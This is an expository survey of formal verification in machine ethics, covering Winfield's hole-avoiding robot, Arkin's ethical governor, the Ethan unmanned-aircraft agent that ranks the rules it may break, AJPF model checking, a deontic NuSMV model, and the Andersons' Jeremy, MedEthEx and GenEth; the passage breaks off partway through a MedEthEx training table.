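# Formal verification of machine ethical choices: ethical plan selection, GenEth, the deontic cognitive event calculus and consequence engines

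## What it means to check a machine's ethical decision

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take ethics into account when they make decisions. Since the mid-2000s, several research groups have built small working systems. These include an unmanned-aircraft agent that ranks the rules it may break; GenEth, which learns a principle from ethicists' verdicts; the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic in which a program can prove that an act is permissible; and robots in Bristol that simulate the consequences of an action before taking it. Some of the builders have also attempted formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property.

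The need to check machines' ethical decisions is fairly recent. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018), in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, point out that industrial robots could always hurt people but worked in segregated spaces that only trained staff entered, while the machines that did share space with the public, such as pool cleaners, were physically unable to do harm. Driverless cars and assisted-living devices share space with the public and can hurt people.

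A thought experiment in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) illustrates the problem. A robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot can stand still, go straight on, or turn left or right. Its software simulates each action and scores the predicted outcome for each party from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still or turns left, it stays safe, but the person falls in and scores 10. If it turns right, it will probably bump into her at low speed, which scores 4 for both of them but keeps her out of the hole. Whenever the robot's choice affects the outcome for the person, its rule selects the action that is least unsafe for her, so it turns right.

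Before releasing a robot that knocks into people to keep them from falling into a hole, its builders would need to check for several kinds of error. A programmer may have mistyped the rule. The simulation may predict a fall when the person would have stopped at the edge, or the sensors may place the hole a metre from where it is. A shout might have worked better than a collision, but the robot may have no way to shout. The program may also do exactly what its builders intended and still be wrong, since many people would object to a machine that knocks into them for their own good. A mathematical proof can rule out the mistyped rule. Checking the sensors and predictions requires measurement, and no proof can establish whether the builders should have wanted that rule.

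### Kinds of ethical machine

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor (2009), sorts machines by how much ethics they contain. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples are a cockpit device that warns pilots of approaching ground and a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent, of which the standard example is a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

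Moor thought research should aim for explicit ethical agents, and the systems named above are all attempts to build them within narrow domains. But Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. The robot at the hole is a fair example. It represents harm to a person and compares outcomes, but all its ethics fits in one if-then rule. Winfield and colleagues do not claim that the robot is ethical in any formal sense.

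Dennis and Slavkovik hold that implicit agents are clearly better than explicit ones where they suffice, because engineers can evaluate the moral choices while they build the machine. They think explicit reasoning is justified only where the context is too unpredictable or too complex for engineers to settle those choices in advance. Checking is also hardest in those conditions.

How a machine gets its ethics matters as much as how extensive those ethics are. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) adopt a distinction from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. In a top-down approach, people choose a set of ethical rules, perhaps from an established moral theory, and write a decision procedure around it. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns right from wrong without explicit guidance from any one theory, for instance by learning from examples. A hybrid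 approach starts with some rules or values and modifies them.

Top-down encoding suits verification because the rules are explicit and stay fixed while the system is in use, so engineers can examine them before switching the machine on, but somebody has to write them. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, objects that such encodings assume people can enumerate their moral intuitions. More practically, Charisi and colleagues point out that a phrase like "do no harm" has many readings, that a program can hold only a restricted one, and that somebody must still decide which sensor values count as harm.

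Learning from examples avoids the enumeration but may leave the checker with something opaque. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe the choice as a compromise, because symbolic systems are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale better. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains a proposal to combine the two by letting a system learn the softer ethical concepts through reward while formal methods enforce the well-established rules. GenEth also learns from cases, but it produces a logical rule that a person can inspect.

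### Verification and validation

In every approach, the builders produce an ethical encoding, which is the set of rules, ranks, duties, utilities or scores that represents their ethical judgements in the machine. Verification establishes whether the system satisfies a stated property, such as always following the encoding. Validation is the attempt to find out whether the property and the encoding are what people want.

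A proof that a robot takes the most ethical option shows only that its choice follows the policy it was given, not that the policy itself is right. *Formal Raising* (2026) includes this qualifier when it describes the aircraft agent as selecting the most ethical plan available "according to a specified policy". Dennis and Slavkovik attach a similar condition to systems that reason by formal proof, whose conclusions are correct so long as the concepts supplied capture the values of the community the system serves. The proof does not test whether the concepts capture those values.

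Lack of formal evaluation is a more common failing in the field than overconfidence in proofs. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) reports that most implementations of machine ethics are evaluated only informally, often with a handful of example scenarios, or not at all, and that very few come with a formal proof.

### Two rules and three situations

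A toy version of the robot at the hole shows what the main kinds of check can establish. Suppose the robot runs on two rules.

- Rule A: if a person is walking toward the hole, block the way.
- Rule B: if the path to the goal is clear, drive to the goal.

The programmer has forgotten to say which rule takes priority when both apply, so the program may follow either. Its builders have three situations in mind.

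| Situation | Path to the goal | Who is walking toward the hole | Rules that apply | What people would want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | nobody | B | drive on |
| 2 | clear | a pedestrian looking at her phone | A and B | block her way |
| 3 | obstructed | an engineer on his way down to repair a pipe | A | let him pass |

The property they would like to establish is that whenever a person is walking toward the hole, the robot blocks the way.

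Model checking explores every execution of a finite model or program and tests the property on each. Logicians write M ⊨ φ to mean that the property φ holds in the model M. Situation 2 has two executions, one for each rule the program might pick, and in one the robot drives past the pedestrian. The model checker reports that execution as a counterexample. The programmer then gives rule A priority over rule B, runs the check again, and finds no violation.

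In theorem proving, we describe the system with axioms ψ and derive the property φ from them by rules of inference, written ⊢ ψ → φ. The property follows directly from rule A and its new priority over rule B, in every situation, including those nobody listed. But the theorem is only about the axioms, so if the robot's code departs from them, the robot can still drive past the pedestrian even though the theorem is true.

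The difference in coverage matters if the builders want to check that the robot always has a rule to follow. A model checker covering only the three situations would confirm this. A theorem prover could not derive it, because neither rule applies when nobody is near the hole and the path is obstructed. Anyone modelling a program this small would include all four combinations and catch the gap, but in a large program somebody has to decide what the model leaves out, and the reliability of the result depends on that decision. Dyoub and Lisi list missing rules (incompleteness) as a fault alongside inconsistency, circularity and redundancy. They detect all four by translating the rules into a Petri net, a graph that shows which rules can trigger which others. Like model checking and theorem proving, this method requires no view about ethics.

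Testing against human judgement can reveal a fault in the property itself. The builders ask ordinary people or ethicists what the robot should do in the three situations, then compare the answers with what it does. The repaired robot agrees with them in situations 1 and 2, but in situation 3 it blocks the engineer, and they disagree. Neither the model checker nor the prover could have found this fault, because the property requires the robot to block the engineer.

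Testing also has limits. The unrepaired robot might have picked rule A on the day of the test and passed. A robot that handles three situations well may still get a fourth wrong, and the judges may disagree among themselves, which is why Moor would give more weight to a robot's justifications than to how often it agrees with people. The Ethical Turing Test that Michael and Susan Anderson apply to GenEth is a test of this kind, with ethicists as the judges.

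### Agents with beliefs and plans

Rule A refers to a person walking toward the hole, but the program has access only to what its sensors have reported. A BDI agent, a program organised around beliefs, desires and intentions, makes this difference between the facts and the program's information explicit. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes beliefs as the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which is probably incomplete and possibly wrong. Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. These are technical terms. A belief here is an entry in a store of facts, and it does not imply that the program has an inner life.

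The programmer gives the agent initial beliefs and a set of plans. Each plan consists of a triggering event, the beliefs the agent must hold, and a list of steps. In Fisher and colleagues' example, the trigger is the goal of eating, and the agent must believe that it has money and that it has no food. The steps are to adopt the goal of getting to the shop, buy food, adopt the goal of getting home, eat, and record the belief that it has eaten. In each cycle, the agent takes in perceptions and messages, selects an intention and a plan, and executes the next steps.

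Model checking suits discrete choices of this sort. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) explores every possible execution of a BDI program. It checks the code that the agent will run in operation, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains, so it needs no hand-made model of the agent. To represent the outside world, the checker feeds the agent random perceptions and follows every branch, covering both the arrival and the absence of a given signal.

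The properties combine two kinds of operator. The temporal operator □, read "always", means that what follows holds at every moment of an execution; its companion ◇ means "at some future moment". The operator B means "the agent believes". One of the aviation rules that Fisher and colleagues verified, on an agent flying a simulated aircraft, forbids taxiing without permission, and it comes out as

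□(B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven)

This formula means that at every moment, if the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance. The formula does not specify whether the control tower gave clearance.

Fisher and colleagues deliberately verify only the agent's choices and leave the effects of those choices to other methods, because nobody has an exact model of the real world. One of their agents controls a search robot after an earthquake. They show that whenever it believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. This property still holds if the robot's sensors miss a survivor under the rubble, and they count the robot as correct because it made the best decision it could with the information it had. They want to distinguish a machine that knowingly chooses something dangerous from one that does so unknowingly, much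 as we do with people.

This seems a reasonable standard for a decision-maker but a weak one for a whole robot, since an agent with terrible sensors can meet it every time. The authors accept that the accuracy of the beliefs needs a separate analysis. The narrower check still finds real mistakes. When they failed to verify that a satellite's agent would always return to its path, they discovered that a badly timed message could make the agent try to reach two positions at once.

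### Governors, and four questions

A common design puts an agent's ethical reasoning in a separate component, an ethical governor, which evaluates proposed actions and filters or ranks them before the machine carries them out. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the idea to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech, whose governor for autonomous weapons is usually credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. It intercepts any command that involves lethal force, puts the available evidence into logical form, and tests the command against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the command violates a prohibition or leaves an obligation unfulfilled, the governor vetoes it. Otherwise it searches for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position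 that makes hitting the target most likely while keeping collateral damage low. Arkin later adapted the design to monitor conversations between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers and intervene at signs of trouble such as raised voices.

A separate governor is convenient to verify, because a model checker can test what it selects under every combination of ethical information. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) calls the governor in Winfield's robots appealing, but notes that without verification nobody can be certain that it takes the most ethical options. A governor's choices also depend on the rest of the system. Dennis and Fisher note that most implemented systems only veto or order the actions that another component proposes, so if every proposal is bad, even the best of them is bad.

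To compare one system with another, it helps to put the same four questions to each:

1. What do people have to supply?
2. How does the machine choose?
3. What does the check compare with what?
4. What do the builders assume about the sensors, the predictions and the available options?

In Arkin's governor, people supply the prohibitions and obligations, and the machine chooses by vetoing options and then searching for the least collateral damage. The evidence for the governor comes from case studies. Dennis and Slavkovik add that its reasoning is not grounded in a formal logical theory, so its deductions do not inherit the correctness of a theorem prover. Arkin's group openly stated that it assumed accurate identification of targets "despite the fog of war", and its case studies gave the governor that information in advance. Dennis and Slavkovik find the same reliance on ready-made, sometimes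 highly nuanced information throughout the machine ethics literature, though authors seldom state it.

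## An aircraft agent that ranks the rules it may break

A governor that can only veto needs at least one acceptable option, and sometimes there is none. An unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail on the runway may hit something whichever way it steers. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster, all then at the University of Liverpool, built an agent for such emergencies. It ranks the rules it might have to break and carries out the available plan whose violations rank as least serious.

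Dennis, Fisher and colleagues' 2013 conference paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, set out the ranking, three worked emergencies and a first round of verification. In a 2016 journal article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, they claimed to show formally that the agent executes, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". The ranks, plans and timings for the emergencies come from the 2013 paper, and the general definitions of a principle and a policy come from the 2016 article, as Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate them in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*.

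### From the Rules of the Air to ranked concerns

The work began with the problem of certifying unmanned aircraft. The manufacturer of a piloted aircraft must show that the machine is safe, but can assume that a qualified crew will fly it. If there is no pilot, the manufacturer must also show that the software makes acceptable decisions. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues started with the written rules that pilots follow. They model-checked an agent with 44 plans against three of the UK's Rules of the Air: aircraft meeting head-on must each turn right, an aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise, and no aircraft may taxi without permission.

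Pilots also know when to depart from the rules. If an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a pilot who turns right as the rule requires makes a collision more likely. Webster and colleagues added plans that account for what the other aircraft appears about to do, rewrote the property to match, and verified the agent again. But somebody had to foresee that case and write a plan for it. Dennis and colleagues wanted an agent that could also cope when nobody had written a suitable plan, as we expect a human pilot to disregard the Rules of the Air to save a life.

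Their ethical rules, which they call ethical concerns, are therefore soft constraints that the agent may violate when it has no better option. A formal concern is abstract and applies everywhere. The 2013 paper gives four examples, which they rank from the worst violation to the least serious: harming people, harming animals, damaging the aircraft itself and damaging property.

An aircraft cannot act on "do not harm people" until somebody specifies what would count as harm in its present situation. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground and be harmless when it is in the air. So for each context, which in the prototype means a phase of flight such as taxiing or landing, the builders write substantive concerns of the form

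E(c, φ, i)

Here c is the context, φ is the concrete outcome to avoid, and i is a whole number giving its rank. A higher number means a worse violation. The ethical policy for a context is the ranked list of its concerns.

The journal paper restates the definitions in a more general form. Eφ means that φ is an ethical principle in force, so the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. A policy is a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of such principles and ≥ is a total order that permits ties. Eφ₁ ≥ Eφ₂ means that violating φ₁ is no more unethical than violating φ₂. Every policy also contains a dummy principle that nothing can violate, presumably so that a plan that violates no real principle has a place in the order.

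All the concerns in a policy apply at once, so an aircraft that must hit something still has a duty not to damage the runway lights. Dennis and colleagues contrast this with contrary-to-duty imperatives, a standard topic in deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), where a secondary duty applies only after someone has breached the primary one.

### Comparing two plans

Most plans in an emergency violate several concerns, so the agent needs a rule for comparing sets of violations. According to the 2013 definition, plan p₁ is more ethical than plan p₂ in either of two cases:

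- p₂ violates some concern with a higher rank than anything p₁ violates; or
- at some rank, p₁ violates fewer concerns than p₂, and at every higher rank the two plans' violations match one for one.

If neither plan beats the other, they count as equally ethical. The printed definition has a slip in the case about a higher rank, where it compares the violations of p₂ with themselves, and no concern can outrank itself. The worked examples make clear that the authors meant p₁.

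The agent compares plans by their violations at the most serious rank first, and moves to the next rank down only if they tie. No number of minor violations can therefore outweigh a major one. The agent will choose a plan that breaks ten concerns of rank 1 over a plan that breaks a single concern of rank 2, so whoever sets the ranks has to accept that result.

*Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of slides by Dennis from 2021, presents the ranking as an implementation of prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that bind us unless a weightier duty overrides them. Her wording of the order differs slightly from the 2013 definition and reappears in *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023). Her version sets aside the concerns that both plans violate, and if the worst remaining concerns are equally bad, the plan with more violations is worse.

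The two versions can rank plans differently. Suppose plan A violates one concern of rank 4 and one of rank 3, while plan B violates a different concern of rank 4 and two of rank 1. Under the 2013 definition, plan B is better because it violates nothing at rank 3. Under the version on the slides, plan A is better because it has two violations rather than three. This difference doesn't affect the choice of plan in any of the published emergencies, but a proof that the agent picks "the most ethical plan" would mean something different under each version.

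### How the agent runs

The team wrote the prototype in Ethan, their extension of Gwendolen, the BDI language that Webster and colleagues had used. Gwendolen plans have the same form as those of other BDI programs. In the brake-failure program, for instance, the plan for following a route requires the agent to believe that all is well, which it infers when it has no belief that the brakes have failed.

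Ethan adds a store of ranked concerns and a record of the plans the agent has already tried. The cycle runs as follows:

1. The agent looks in its ordinary library for a plan that fits its goal and beliefs and that it has not yet tried for this goal.
2. If it finds one, it carries it out and records the attempt.
3. If it finds none, it sends an external planner its goal and the ethical concerns relevant to the situation.
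4. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it risks violating.
5. The agent carries out the most ethical of these plans. If that plan fails to achieve the goal, the agent moves on to the next most ethical.

The planner receives the concerns but not their ranks. The team could have sent it the whole policy and asked for the best plan, but preferred to keep the policy private to the aircraft.

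Ethical ranking begins only at step 5, when no ordinary plans are left. In slides, Dennis calls this "ethical reasoning as a fall back". The justification is the assumption that ordinary plans are ethical by default and that earlier verification has shown they comply with the Rules of the Air. This keeps everyday flight simple and easy to check. It also means that the agent will try a lawful plan before it checks whether another would be better, and that it will not retry a plan that has failed for the current goal, even if circumstances have changed.

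### Three emergencies

Dennis and colleagues worked out three scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force fast-jet navigator and a private pilot. In place of a general planner, they used hard-coded stand-ins that return prepared options for each case. The table shows those options, the concerns each one puts at risk, the ranks of those concerns, and each option's place in the plan order.

| Emergency | Option | Concerns at risk (rank) | Place |
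|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Turn left off the runway | airport hardware (2), own aircraft (1) | 1 |
| | Turn right off the runway | people (3), own aircraft (1) | 2 |
| | Continue straight on | manned aircraft (4) | 3 |
| Erratic intruder | Turn left | right-turn rule (2) | 1 |
| | Return to base | collision with aircraft (4) | 2 |
| | Emergency landing | collision with aircraft (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2) | 3 |
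| Low fuel | Land on an empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot rule (2) | 1 |
| | Land in a field with power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot rule (2), own aircraft (1) | 2 |
| | Land in a field with people | people (5), 500-foot rule (2) | 3 |

In the brake-failure case, the aircraft is lining up for take-off while a manned aircraft crosses the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed into the area on the right. Once the agent believes that the brakes have failed, it no longer believes that all is well, and every ordinary plan becomes unavailable. Of the three routes the planner offers, the aircraft takes the left turn, which risks nothing worse than hitting the lights, at rank 2.

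In the intruder case, an unknown aircraft, which may be hostile or flown by a badly trained pilot, approaches head-on during cruise. The agent follows the Rules of the Air by turning right and waits, but the danger does not pass. Turning right is its only ordinary plan for avoiding a collision, so it consults the planner. It turns left, but the intruder matches the turn. The agent then tries the next plan, returning to base, which works. Both returning to base and making an emergency landing risk a collision with an aircraft, but the agent prefers to return because landing also risks hitting objects on the ground.

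When fuel runs low and the agent can find no safe landing site, it rules out the field with people in it because harm to people has the highest rank. Landing on the public road or in the field with power lines risks damage to critical infrastructure, a rank 4 violation. The aircraft lands on the road because only the field with power lines also carries the risk of a rank 3 violation.

These choices are sensible, but the ranks behind them do not quite agree with the general formal policy, which each context's policy is defined to refine. The general policy treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, yet the brake-failure and fuel cases rank it as the least serious, below damage to runway lights and power lines. The scenario ranks are arguably better for an aircraft with nobody on board. The prototype does not compare the two levels, so people have to notice such mismatches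 themselves.

### What the model checker established

Dennis and colleagues verified the intruder scenario with AJPF, the model checker for BDI programs. According to Fisher and Dennis's tutorial *Verifiable Autonomy*, AJPF runs the agent's code on a modified Java virtual machine that records every choice and can backtrack to try the alternatives. At the same time, a monitoring process checks for any execution that would violate the property being verified.

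AJPF's property language had operators for belief but none for ethics, so the team changed the agent to store extra beliefs. The agent believes concern(φ) whenever the plan it has selected violates φ. Belief rules define others_violate(L), which holds when every plan the agent has not yet tried violates at least one concern in the list L.

For the intruder scenario, φ₁ is the right-turn rule, φ₂ is the 500-foot rule, φ₃ is not colliding with objects on the ground and φ₄ is not colliding with aircraft. The team let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that each plan might succeed or fail, and verified four properties:

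- □(B concern(φ₁) → B others_violate({φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄})): whenever the agent's plan breaks the right-turn rule, every untried plan violates at least one of the four concerns.
- □(B concern(φ₂) → B others_violate({φ₂, φ₃, φ₄})): whenever its plan breaks the 500-foot rule, every untried plan breaks that rule or risks a collision.
- □(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate({φ₃, φ₄})): whenever its plan risks hitting objects on the ground, every untried plan risks hitting such objects or an aircraft.
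- □(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate({φ₄})): whenever its plan risks hitting an aircraft, so does every untried plan.

Each property took between 21 and 25 seconds to verify on a 3.06 GHz iMac with 4 GB of memory, which is slow for a state space of only 54 states. Verification is slow because the checker runs the real program instead of an abstract model of it. Webster and colleagues had found that checking a single Rule of the Air took minutes or hours on a Gwendolen agent but milliseconds on a simpler model in SPIN, a conventional model checker. Dennis and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open how well the approach scales. They also dislike having added beliefs purely for verification, since such beliefs could in principle change how the program runs.

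Together, the four properties show that when the chosen plan violates a concern, every remaining plan violates something at least as serious. This is weaker than showing that the agent follows the plan order. After turning left in vain, a faulty agent could make an emergency landing instead of returning to base. The plan order forbids this because the landing puts two extra concerns at risk. All four properties would still hold, because the landing violates φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄, returning to base violates φ₄, and φ₄ appears in every list. The authors note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option, but the 2013 paper contains no results for them.

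The properties are stricter than the policy in one respect. The right-turn rule and the 500-foot rule both have rank 2, yet φ₁ is missing from the list for φ₂. If the planner had offered a plan that broke only the 500-foot rule, the agent could have chosen it over turning left without violating its policy, but the check would have failed. This case does not arise with the three plans in this scenario.

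Dennis's slides list three ways in which the group branched the search across its work on the aircraft:

- **Varying the violations.** The plans had no particular content, and the checker tried every combination of violated concerns. The aircraft always selected the least unethical plan.
- **Varying which plans were available.** The plans and their consequences stayed fixed. The aircraft landed on a road only if there was no field to land in.
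- **Varying whether plans succeeded.** The plans, consequences and availability stayed fixed. The aircraft again always selected the least unethical plan, as in the intruder scenario of 2013.

Varying the violations gives the most general result about the selection mechanism because it does not depend on a particular list of emergencies. The available plans can also be varied, which is closer to a test case. Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate the version from the journal work, in which an aircraft making an emergency landing has up to four options: a field with overhead power lines, a field containing people, an empty public road and an empty field. The checker tried every combination, and the team confirmed that the aircraft used the road only when the empty field was unavailable. Dennis and Fisher class this as a check on whether the builders picked the right rules, since the desired landing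 had been decided beforehand.

### A ranking printed upside down

The 2013 paper ranks the concerns for the brake-failure case in opposite orders in its text and its program listing, which makes it a good test of what these checks can catch. In the text, the ranks rise from 1 for damage to the aircraft itself to 4 for a collision with a manned aircraft. In the listing, labelled fragment 4.1, damage to the aircraft itself has rank 4, airport hardware 3, people 2 and a manned aircraft 1.

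| Option | Ranks violated, according to the text | Ranks violated, according to the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left, toward the lights | 2, 1 | 4, 3 |
| Turn right, toward the staff member | 3, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Continue, toward the manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

With the listed ranks, the same plan order produces the opposite result. Continuing straight on violates only a concern of rank 1, so the agent would drive into the manned aircraft. If that option were unavailable, it would turn right, toward the person, because both turns violate a concern of rank 4 but turning left, into the runway lights, also violates one of rank 3.

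This is probably a mistake made in preparing the listing, because the paper describes the agent as turning left, and the listing for the intruder case gives higher numbers to worse violations, as the text does. But a programmer could easily make the same mistake in a working system, and whether verification would catch it depends on how someone writes the property.

Suppose the property is that the agent never selects a plan when its policy ranks another available plan as more ethical. An agent with the reversed ranks satisfies this property in every execution. Its policy ranks hitting a manned aircraft as the least serious violation, so it would hit one rather than break any other rule on the list, and the model checker would still report success.

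Suppose somebody writes the properties in the style of the intruder case, spelling out the intended order in the formula. One property would require that whenever the agent's plan risks hitting a manned aircraft, every untried plan does too. The misnumbered agent violates this property because it continues straight on when it could still turn left without putting the manned aircraft at risk, and the counterexample shows this error. The formula exposes the error because it states the order independently of the numbers in the policy.

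Webster and colleagues had already shown this effect by deliberately removing the priority their agent was supposed to give collision avoidance over navigation. Without it, an aircraft near an aerodrome would start turning right to avoid an oncoming object and then turn left to correct its course. The model checker found the error when they verified the rule about turning right, which they had taken from the Rules of the Air and not from the agent's program.

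A second statement helps only if it is independent of the first. If one person copies the ranks from the policy into the formulas, or writes both from the same mistaken view, any error will be in both and the check will still pass. The Rules of the Air are set out in an official document, but ranking hitting runway lights against hitting a member of staff relies on somebody's judgement, so it would make sense for different people to write the policy and the properties. The 2013 paper reports no verification of the brake-failure case.

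### Labels, degrees and contexts

Even with the correct ranks, the agent's choice depends on how accurately the planner labels its plans. In the intruder case, the planner labels turning left as a breach of the right-turn rule only, which leaves out the risk of a collision. The rule makes both aircraft turn right so that they pass each other safely. If the intruder belatedly obeys it while the agent turns left, the two will head for the same side. A more cautious planner would have added the risk of hitting an aircraft to the label. Turning left would then violate concerns of ranks 4 and 2, while returning to base would violate only the concern of rank 4. The agent would therefore return to base first, and the model checker would verify that behaviour too.

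Looking back on Ethan in 2018, Dennis and Fisher describe these annotations as an input from the planning system, and the aircraft does not check them. This is a strong assumption, because predicting which plans endanger whom is probably harder than ranking the dangers, and the prototype's planners had the answers hard-coded. As with a BDI agent's other beliefs, somebody else has to establish that the annotations are right, which is why the qualifier "to the best of its beliefs" matters so much in the 2016 claim.

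The labels also leave out how severe and how likely a harm is. Dennis and colleagues state that they consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree, so a field with one person at the far end gets the same label as a field full of spectators. If turning right had a one in a thousand chance of hitting the staff member and turning left was certain to wreck the lights and the aircraft, the agent would still turn left. Many people would agree with that choice, but the agent would make the same one if the chance were one in a billion, which begins to look like a mistake.

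Adding probabilities would require a substantial change, because the agent orders plans by comparing ranks alone. If a small chance of a grave harm can matter less than a near certainty of a lesser one, the builders need some way to trade the two off. Dennis and Fisher list the severity and uncertainty of outcomes among the things that nobody yet knows how to annotate properly. They add that there is no settled account of what makes a suitable ethical feature. Ethan, for example, treats colliding with people and colliding with aircraft as separate concerns, although both are about safety. Such choices affect the results because the agent counts violations to break ties. In the low-fuel case, it prefers the road to the field with power lines because the power lines count both as critical infrastructure and as objects on the ground. If the builders had merged those two concerns at rank 4, the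 agent would still prefer the road, but only because landing in the field puts the aircraft itself at risk, a concern at rank 1.

The prototype also assumes that its designers know every context in advance and that the aircraft is in exactly one at a time. Both assumptions matter to the mathematics. Suppose an aircraft is in two overlapping contexts, one that ranks φ₁ below φ₂ and another that ranks φ₁ below φ₃. Neither context ranks φ₂ against φ₃, so the agent has no basis for choosing between a plan that violates φ₂ and a plan that violates φ₃. The order is no longer total, and a "most ethical plan" may not exist.

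Dennis and colleagues suggest representing each unknown context as an agent. An aircraft arriving at an unfamiliar airport would send the airport's agent its formal concerns, such as not harming people, and receive a list of the outcomes that would breach them there. It could do this without revealing its ranking. They left this for future work, and the scheme would again require the aircraft to trust the list it receives.

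### Sorting actions instead of ranking them

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* describes attempts to verify ethical choices as usually judging each choice to be either ethical or not. It cites the aircraft agent, which ranks the rules it may break, as a "less dichotomous" alternative that can find the least bad option when every option is unethical.

A later either-or system illustrates the contrast drawn in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020). In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, a 2025 conference paper, Ghosh and Smith adapted an aircraft scenario from the 2016 article. Their unmanned aircraft has to taxi past obstacles such as buildings and support vehicles and then take off. They sort its actions into obligatory, permissible and forbidden ones. For example, moving forward is permissible, and turning right where an obstacle is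 in the way is forbidden.

An algorithm then builds a model of everything the aircraft could do, with a transition from each state to every other state. It replaces each transition that involves a forbidden action with a loop that keeps the aircraft in the same state, so the model contains only permitted behaviour. Ghosh and Smith ran six queries on this model with NuSMV, a standard model checker, using versions with between 3 and 40 obstacles. Every query took between about 41 and 116 milliseconds. The query about eventual take-off took about 60 milliseconds with 3 obstacles and only 74 with 40.

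That is far quicker than the 21 to 25 seconds for Ethan, but AJPF ran the agent's own program, whereas NuSMV examined a model of the aircraft's movements. The queries are also less demanding. Five of the six test whether some path exists, such as one on which the aircraft eventually takes off, and the aircraft might never follow that path. None of the six includes obligation or prohibition. Ethics enters the check only through the deletions, so the result depends on whether people put the right actions on the forbidden list.

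The method does require less of those people. Ghosh and Smith point out that it needs knowledge only of the forbidden actions, so nobody has to decide whether hitting a person is worse than hitting a plane. The drawback appears in the brake failure, where turning left, turning right and continuing all lead to a collision. A designer who forbids collisions would forbid all three. The algorithm would then delete all three and leave a loop in which the aircraft stays where it is, which an aircraft without brakes cannot do.

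## GenEth: learning an ethical principle from ethicists' judgements

The aircraft agent works only if someone has ranked the possible violations by severity in advance. Such rankings are hard to write in the abstract, but people can often say with some confidence what should happen in a particular case. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, have built a series of programs that learn from these judgements. Ethicists specify which of two actions is better in each of several cases, and the program derives a general principle that agrees with all of their answers. GenEth is the version meant to work in any domain.

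### From Ross's duties to MedEthEx

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the Andersons' first program, Jeremy, which was utilitarian. For each person an action would affect, Jeremy takes as input how much pleasure or displeasure the action would bring, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. The team thought a machine could do this at least as well as a person, but they rejected utilitarianism because it can permit killing one person to save five. They report that most ethicists find such violations of individual rights unacceptable.

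They turned instead to Ross's seven prima facie duties: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. These duties often conflict, and Ross offered no way to settle a conflict except intuition. Anderson and colleagues objected that people could then justify whatever they wanted to do by declaring the convenient duty the weightiest. To address this, they borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which involves going back and forth between verdicts on cases and general principles, and revising the principles as new cases come in.

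MedEthEx applies this method to a single medical dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program uses three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Each action gets a whole-number score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction.

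The dilemma allows only 18 combinations (3 × 3 × 2), because the harm at stake can be none, some or severe, the benefit at stake also has three levels, and the patient's decision either is or isn't fully autonomous. The team trained MedEthEx on four of the 18. Each number in the table is the degree for the correct action minus the degree for the other action.

| Why the patient refuses | Correct action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
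|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing religious beliefs forbid the antibiotic that would probably save his life | accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
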